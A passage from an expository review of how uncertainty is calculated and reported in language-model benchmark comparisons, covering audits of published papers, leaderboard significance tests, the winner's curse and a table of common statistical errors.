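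Giving each model a single rating also discards information about particular pairs. If A beats C 64% of the time, and B and C each win half their matchups, Bradley–Terry predicts that A will beat B 64% of the time. If direct votes between A and B are evenly split, the fitted ratings will predict a win rate for A between 50% and 64%. Wang objects that this merges head-to-head results with background comparisons and leaves prediction noise unspecified. For a question about one pair, it helps to look at the direct votes too, although there may be few of them.

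The intervals also depend on what the analyst resamples. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), which ranks models on reading documents from web pages, resamples 1,113 pages as clusters, keeping all the comparisons on each page together. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) instead resamples individual wins and losses as if they were independent, and notes that its intervals leave out uncertainty from new answers, retrained models, a change of judge and a different tournament design. More votes of the same kind would narrow those intervals without reducing that uncertainty.

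## What audits of published comparisons have found

Researchers have counted several times how many published comparisons report any uncertainty, but nobody appears to have counted how many calculate it correctly. The evidence on how many claims would still be supported after a correct calculation comes from a handful of benchmarks and leaderboards.

### How many papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers appeared at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Such papers usually include a table of model scores, but comparing models isn't always their purpose. The 16% is approximate because the reviewers' agreement was only moderate. On the 46 papers they coded twice, it averaged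 0.52 across 30 questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Anand audited papers that compare systems using a language-model judge. Five searches, fixed in advance, found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. Anand drew 320 of them at random and found 227 with a comparison of this kind:

| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Names the judge model | 91.2% |
| States the number of items | 70.0% |
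| Reports any uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Gives the judge's exact version | 38.8% |
| States whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Controls the order of answers | 15.9% |

(A caption in the paper gives the total as 92, but these percentages correspond to whole numbers of papers only if the total is 227.)

A language model coded the papers, and a person then coded 30 of them without seeing its answers. Their codes matched 88% of the time. Anand's abstract puts the share of papers reporting uncertainty at 46% to 67%, so 45.8% is a low estimate.

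The 15.9% for answer order is a share of all 227 papers, but order matters only when a judge compares answers, and many of these papers had judges score one answer at a time. About a third of the improvements Anand extracted from the papers were win rates. If a third of the papers used pairwise judging, nearly half of those controlled the order.

The two audits cover different kinds of paper, so the difference between 16% and 45.8% isn't evidence that reporting has improved. Older surveys found low rates too. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 97 experiments with human ratings from a 2019 language-processing conference. Only 24% reported a significance test, while 63% put the best results in bold or starred them. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) describes a text search of 194 machine-learning papers from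 2017. The phrase "confidence interval" appeared in 11 of them, and a term such as "p-value" or "t-test" in another 11. A paper can mention a test without using one, so the combined share, 11%, is an upper limit.

### How many report it correctly

All these percentages include papers that report any error bar or test, regardless of the formula used, so the share that handle uncertainty correctly must be lower, by an unknown amount. *evalci* cites a 2018 survey by Dror and colleagues, which found that language-processing papers routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests.

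Arawjo describes a common mistake in judged evaluations. Researchers show that a judge agrees well with a small set of human ratings, then run significance tests on the judge's raw scores as if people had given them. Arawjo cites 11 published papers that tested raw scores. A full-text search of the ACM's digital library, a large archive of computing research, found only 10 results for "prediction-powered inference", the correction described earlier. The 11 papers are only examples, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

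### The Llama 3 intervals

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models includes confidence intervals, which Miller calls a notable exception to usual practice. Meta calculated them separately for each model with the formula for right-or-wrong scores, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which makes some intervals too narrow and others too wide.

The intervals are too wide when answers can earn partial credit. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12, but the formula uses 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4. The interval is then $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.7) times as wide as it should be. If only a few answers earn partial credit, the excess width is much smaller.

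The intervals are also too wide for comparing two models on the same items. Wang notes that those for HumanEval extend about 7 points each way. If the two scores are treated as independent, a gap has to exceed about 7 × $\sqrt{2}$, or 10 points, to be distinguished from noise, and many of the gaps in the report are smaller. With a paired analysis, the threshold is typically only about 8 points, so some gaps that look like noise in the report may be real.

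The intervals for reading tests are probably too narrow, because the formula ignores clustering by passage. In Miller's comparison, described earlier, accounting for clustering widened the error bars by a factor of about 3 on DROP but only 1.1 on RACE-H. Those factors come from Anthropic's models and could differ for Llama, though the passages are the same.

Both errors can affect a single interval. DROP has several questions per passage and is usually scored by how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, which gives partial credit. The partial credit makes the interval too wide, and the shared passages make it too narrow. The interval for one model is probably still too narrow, because the partial-credit error would have to be larger than in the example of evenly spread scores to cancel a factor of 3 from clustering. The interval for the gap between two models could be too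 wide or too narrow, since pairing would shrink it and clustering would probably widen it. Only the item-level results can show which effect is larger.

### Published gains on judged benchmarks

Anand extracted 157 headline improvements from the 227 papers. Of these, 53 were win rates, 60 were scores on a scale that converts to 0–5, and 44 were on scales that Anand couldn't convert. Anand then compared the improvements with a "floor", the smallest gap that would be significant with one judge and one run, allowing for the choice of both items and judge.

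| | Win rates | MT-Bench scores, converted to 0–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published gains | 53 | 17 |
| Median gain | 7.0 points | 0.17 |
| Floor | 9.8 to 10.1 points | 0.54 |
| Gains below the floor | 37 (70%) | 17 (100%) |

On MT-Bench's 1–10 scale, the median gain is about 0.3 points and the floor is nearly 1 point. Of the 60 converted scores, 60% to 73% fall below the floor, depending on which benchmark's floor is used. Anand treats this range as an upper limit, because most of those papers used their own tests, for which nobody has measured a floor.

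The other floors also come from separate experiments. The win-rate floor comes from Anand's small pairwise experiment, scaled up to the 500 or 805 items in two popular benchmarks. The MT-Bench comparison is a closer match because it uses the same questions. But Anand's judges and systems differed from those in the 17 papers, and the judges used a general rubric instead of MT-Bench's own template. Using the template would probably not have changed the result, since it lowered the floor only from 0.61 to 0.56 in a matched 30-item test.

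Treating the judge as a random draw matters much more. Anand's estimate of the system-by-judge variance for win rates is 0.0011, so even with unlimited items the floor would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2 \times 0.0011} = 0.092$$

or 9.2 points. Nearly all of the 10-point floor therefore comes from the choice of judge. If a paper claims only that its own judge prefers the new system, that variance drops out, and the floor falls to about 4 points with 500 items and 3 points with 805. The median gain of 7.0 points is well above both. So the figure of 37 out of 53 is mainly evidence about whether the gains would hold with a different judge.

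Even for that purpose, the floor is uncertain. Anand also estimated the system-by-judge variance separately for each order of the answers and got 0.00034 and 0.00075. With unlimited items, these estimates would put the floor at 5.1 or 7.6 points. Using two judges lowers the floor to between 7.1 and 7.5 points, and 27 of the 53 gains still fall below it.

The MT-Bench result is more robust. With the judge fixed, Anand's variances give a floor of about 0.25 for 80 questions. The median gain is 0.17, so at least nine of the 17 gains would still be below that floor.

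None of this shows that a particular gain is false. A real improvement can be smaller than the floor, and an evaluation of that size will usually miss it. Anand also compared pairs of answer sets from the same system, so the true gap was zero, and found significant differences only 2.5% of the time. Anand concludes that the problem is low power, not false positives. But any preference the judge had for that system cancelled out, because it applied to both sets. The check therefore covers noise from items and answers, but not a judge's preference for one of two different systems.

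Anand also asks whether papers that disclose more make better-supported claims. In papers that stated both the judge and the number of items, 14 of 35 gains (40%) exceeded the MT-Bench floor, compared with 6 of 25 (24%) in other papers. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

### Leaderboards with item-level results

Kotawala had the data for a paired analysis. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, 11 of 40 comparisons among five models were unresolved. On MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were unresolved, before allowing for clustering.

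A gap counts as resolved only if it exceeds about 2.80 standard errors, so an unresolved gap can still pass the ordinary significance threshold of 1.96. The gap between the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro falls between the two thresholds (p = 0.007), so only three of the nine gaps on that benchmark are not significant.

Of the 11 unresolved gaps on the other leaderboard, at least seven also miss the ordinary threshold. Six are gaps of 2 points or less that were not significant under any of four tests. The seventh would need 2.8 times as many items to be resolved, so it is 1.67 standard errors from zero.

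The borderline case is the 0.46-point gap mentioned earlier between Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. The p-value is 0.049 or 0.054, depending on the significance test. HellaSwag has only about half the items needed to detect a gap of this size reliably. If the true gap is 0.46 points, a new set of the same size would produce a significant result only about half the time.

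Whether a gap was resolved depended largely on its size. All seven gaps of up to 2 points were unresolved, as were four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved. Correcting for all 40 comparisons raised the number unresolved from 11 to 14. On MMLU-Pro, the same kind of correction left the number unresolved at four. Kotawala cautions that an unresolved gap doesn't mean the models are equal and doesn't overturn a p-value.

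Other leaderboards give very different results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed submissions from 2023 to 2025 to SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with several editions. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) and *APEX-Accounting* (2026) include paired tests of their own rankings. The table counts how many neighbouring pairs differed significantly:

| Leaderboard | Items | Neighbouring pairs | Significant |
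|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, top 30 | 500 | 29 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Lite, top 30 | 299 | 29 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Test | 2,294 | 23 | 14 |
| Legal Research Bench | 413 | 12 | 2 |
| MMLU-Pro, top 10 | 12,032 | 9 | 6 |
| APEX-Accounting | about 160 | 8 | 6 |

These counts depend heavily on how far apart the models are. The top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified solved between 352 and 396 problems, and the median gap between neighbours in the ranking is one problem. Neighbours typically have 61 discordant problems, meaning problems that only one of the two solved. With that many, the exact McNemar test needs a lead of 17 to reach significance, so neighbours could almost never differ significantly. On SWE-bench Test, where the entries range from 0.2% to 52.6%, the median gap is 42 problems.

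Comparing only models with adjacent ranks also understates how well a leaderboard can distinguish models. Of all 435 pairs in the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified, 194 differed significantly before correcting for multiple comparisons, and 41 did after Holm's correction. But *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that most comparisons among the top ten are unresolved, including those between models that aren't adjacent.

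On Legal Research Bench, the two significant gaps were the largest, at 7.3 and 5.3 points, and only the 7.3-point gap remains significant after Holm's correction for 12 comparisons. The top model led by 2.9 points, with 52 discordant questions in its favour and 39 against, which was not significant (p = 0.17). On judged leaderboards of ten models, *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs were indistinguishable, even with a one-sided test, which requires a smaller lead for significance.

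*APEX-Accounting* is a counterexample with far fewer items. Of the 36 gaps between pairs of its nine models, 34 remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and the other two were between models adjacent in the ranking. The models are well spread out, and their graded scores are fairly precise. The intervals for the two exceptions imply paired standard errors of about 2 points, compared with 3.5 for right-or-wrong scores on 160 tasks if the two models disagreed on 20% of them. A small evaluation can support most of a ranking if the models differ enough and the scoring gives credit for partial success.

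### The MMLU gaps in *evalci*

*evalci* reports that, after correction for all 36 pairs of the nine models in the Llama 3 report's MMLU results, 3 of the 8 gaps between models ranked next to each other are not significant. The analysis used an unpaired test because only average scores were available. The lack of significance is probably due more to the missing per-question scores than to the models being similar.

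Before correction, all three gaps are significant even by the unpaired formula:

| Gap | Standard errors, unpaired | p-value | Standard errors if correlation is 0.4 | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points | 2.38 | 0.017 | 3.07 | 0.006 |
| 1.0 points | 2.24 | 0.025 | 2.89 | 0.008 |
| 0.8 points | 2.19 | 0.029 | 2.82 | 0.008 |

The last two columns show the likely effect of pairing. A correlation of 0.4 between the models' right-or-wrong scores is at the low end of the range in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*. With that correlation, all three gaps would be significant after Holm's correction.

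This assumes that the questions are independent. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and if one model is stronger in some of them, the paired standard error could be larger once the analysis accounts for clustering by subject. The published averages are not enough to tell whether it is.

### New records and the winner's curse

Claims to have the best model are also subject to what statisticians call the *winner's curse*. The model with the highest score is often lucky as well as good, so its score tends to overstate its ability. An ordinary error bar doesn't allow for this, because its formula assumes that the analyst chose the model before seeing the scores.

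Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random with replacement from the 500 and ranked 173 models on each draw. They recorded how far the top model's score on each draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. To estimate the inflation in the full ranking, they multiplied the average excess by $\sqrt{268/500}$, because smaller samples are noisier.

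The estimate was 0.9 points for the two models tied for first place, which lowers their score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Across the 14 benchmarks it ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To test the method, the researchers ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still be real improvements, because the previous leader had also come first on the same tasks. Its score was probably inflated too, and some of the inflation cancels in the difference between the scores. A paired test is more direct. If successive leaders disagree on about as many tasks as Liu and colleagues' neighbours do, a rise must be at least 17 tasks to be significant. The median rise was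 four tasks, or 0.8 points.

### Running the models again

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested published claims by rerunning recent mathematical reasoning models with the same software, hardware and settings. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, produced gains that were mostly small and not statistically significant in models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Gains from training directly on worked solutions held up better.

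Many of the original claims relied on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points between runs that differed only in their random seed, and one model's accuracy varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters. According to the audit, the gains from recent methods fall within the range of scores that the original small model produced without them.

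That range is a fair standard for a score from a single run, but it is too strict for an average. The developers' score for DeepScaleR, one of the models, was an average of 16 runs, which reduces prediction noise to a quarter of its single-run level. Averaging more runs does not reduce the data noise from having only 30 problems. The strongest evidence against the claims is therefore that the gains shrank when all the models ran under the same conditions, which suggests that some of the original differences came from the setup.

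Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined whether the leading models' advantages are broad by comparing the top models in pairs on ten public leaderboards from several fields. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average had a lead that was large relative to the lead's variation between tasks, won on more than 60% of tasks, and stayed ahead when up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. More than half of the pairs failed at least one check. These checks aren't significance tests. A model that is much better at mathematics and slightly worse at everything else could fail the second check even if its average lead were real and precisely measured.

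### What nobody has measured

No one appears to have reanalysed a random sample of published model comparisons using item-level results. Anand sampled papers at random but had to assess their claims against floors measured on other systems and judges. Kotawala and Liu et al. had item-level results, but for leaderboards they chose, and few papers make claims such as that the 17th model on a leaderboard beats the 18th. The share of published claims that would fail a correct analysis is therefore unknown, as is the share of "no significant difference" findings that a paired test would overturn.

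Such a study would be difficult with current reporting. A rough check requires at least the judge and the number of items, while a paired test requires the results on every item. Only 64% of the papers in Anand's audit state both the judge and the number of items.

The direction of each error is better established than its frequency. In this table, "too wide" and "too narrow" refer to the error bar for the claim the researchers are making:

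| Practice | Usual effect | Example of the size |
|---|---|---|
| Treating two models' scores on the same items as independent | Too wide | 1.5 times, for the median of Kotawala's 40 comparisons |
| Using the right-or-wrong formula for partial credit | Too wide | 1.7 times, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
| Treating overlapping 95% bars as proof of no difference | Misses real gaps | Requires p below about 0.006 for independent scores with equal errors |
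| Ignoring groups of related items | Usually too narrow | A third of the correct width, for one model on DROP |
| Pooling repeated answers as if they were new items | Too narrow | Half the correct width, for one model in Miller's example with ten answers |
| Using only the spread between reruns for a claim about similar items | Too narrow | 58% of the correct width, for one model in the same example with four runs |
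| Always showing one model's answer first | Bias that the bar doesn't include | 4.3 points of win rate, on average, in Anand's data |
| Counting judgements in both orders as independent | Too narrow if under half of verdicts flip, otherwise too wide | 26% too narrow at a flip rate of 9% |
| Using one judge for a claim about judges in general | Too narrow | 1.3 to 2.8 times, in Anand's data |
| Testing raw judge scores as if they were human ratings | False positives from the judge's bias | p = 0.0002 instead of 0.31, in Arawjo's essay example |
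| Using the normal formula for a perfect score | Too narrow | Zero width |
| Testing every pair of models without correction | More false positives | About a 63% chance of at least one among ten equal models |
| Checking repeatedly and stopping at a significant result | More false positives | 14% instead of 5%, with five checks |
| Taking the top score as the winner's true ability | Score too high | 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified |
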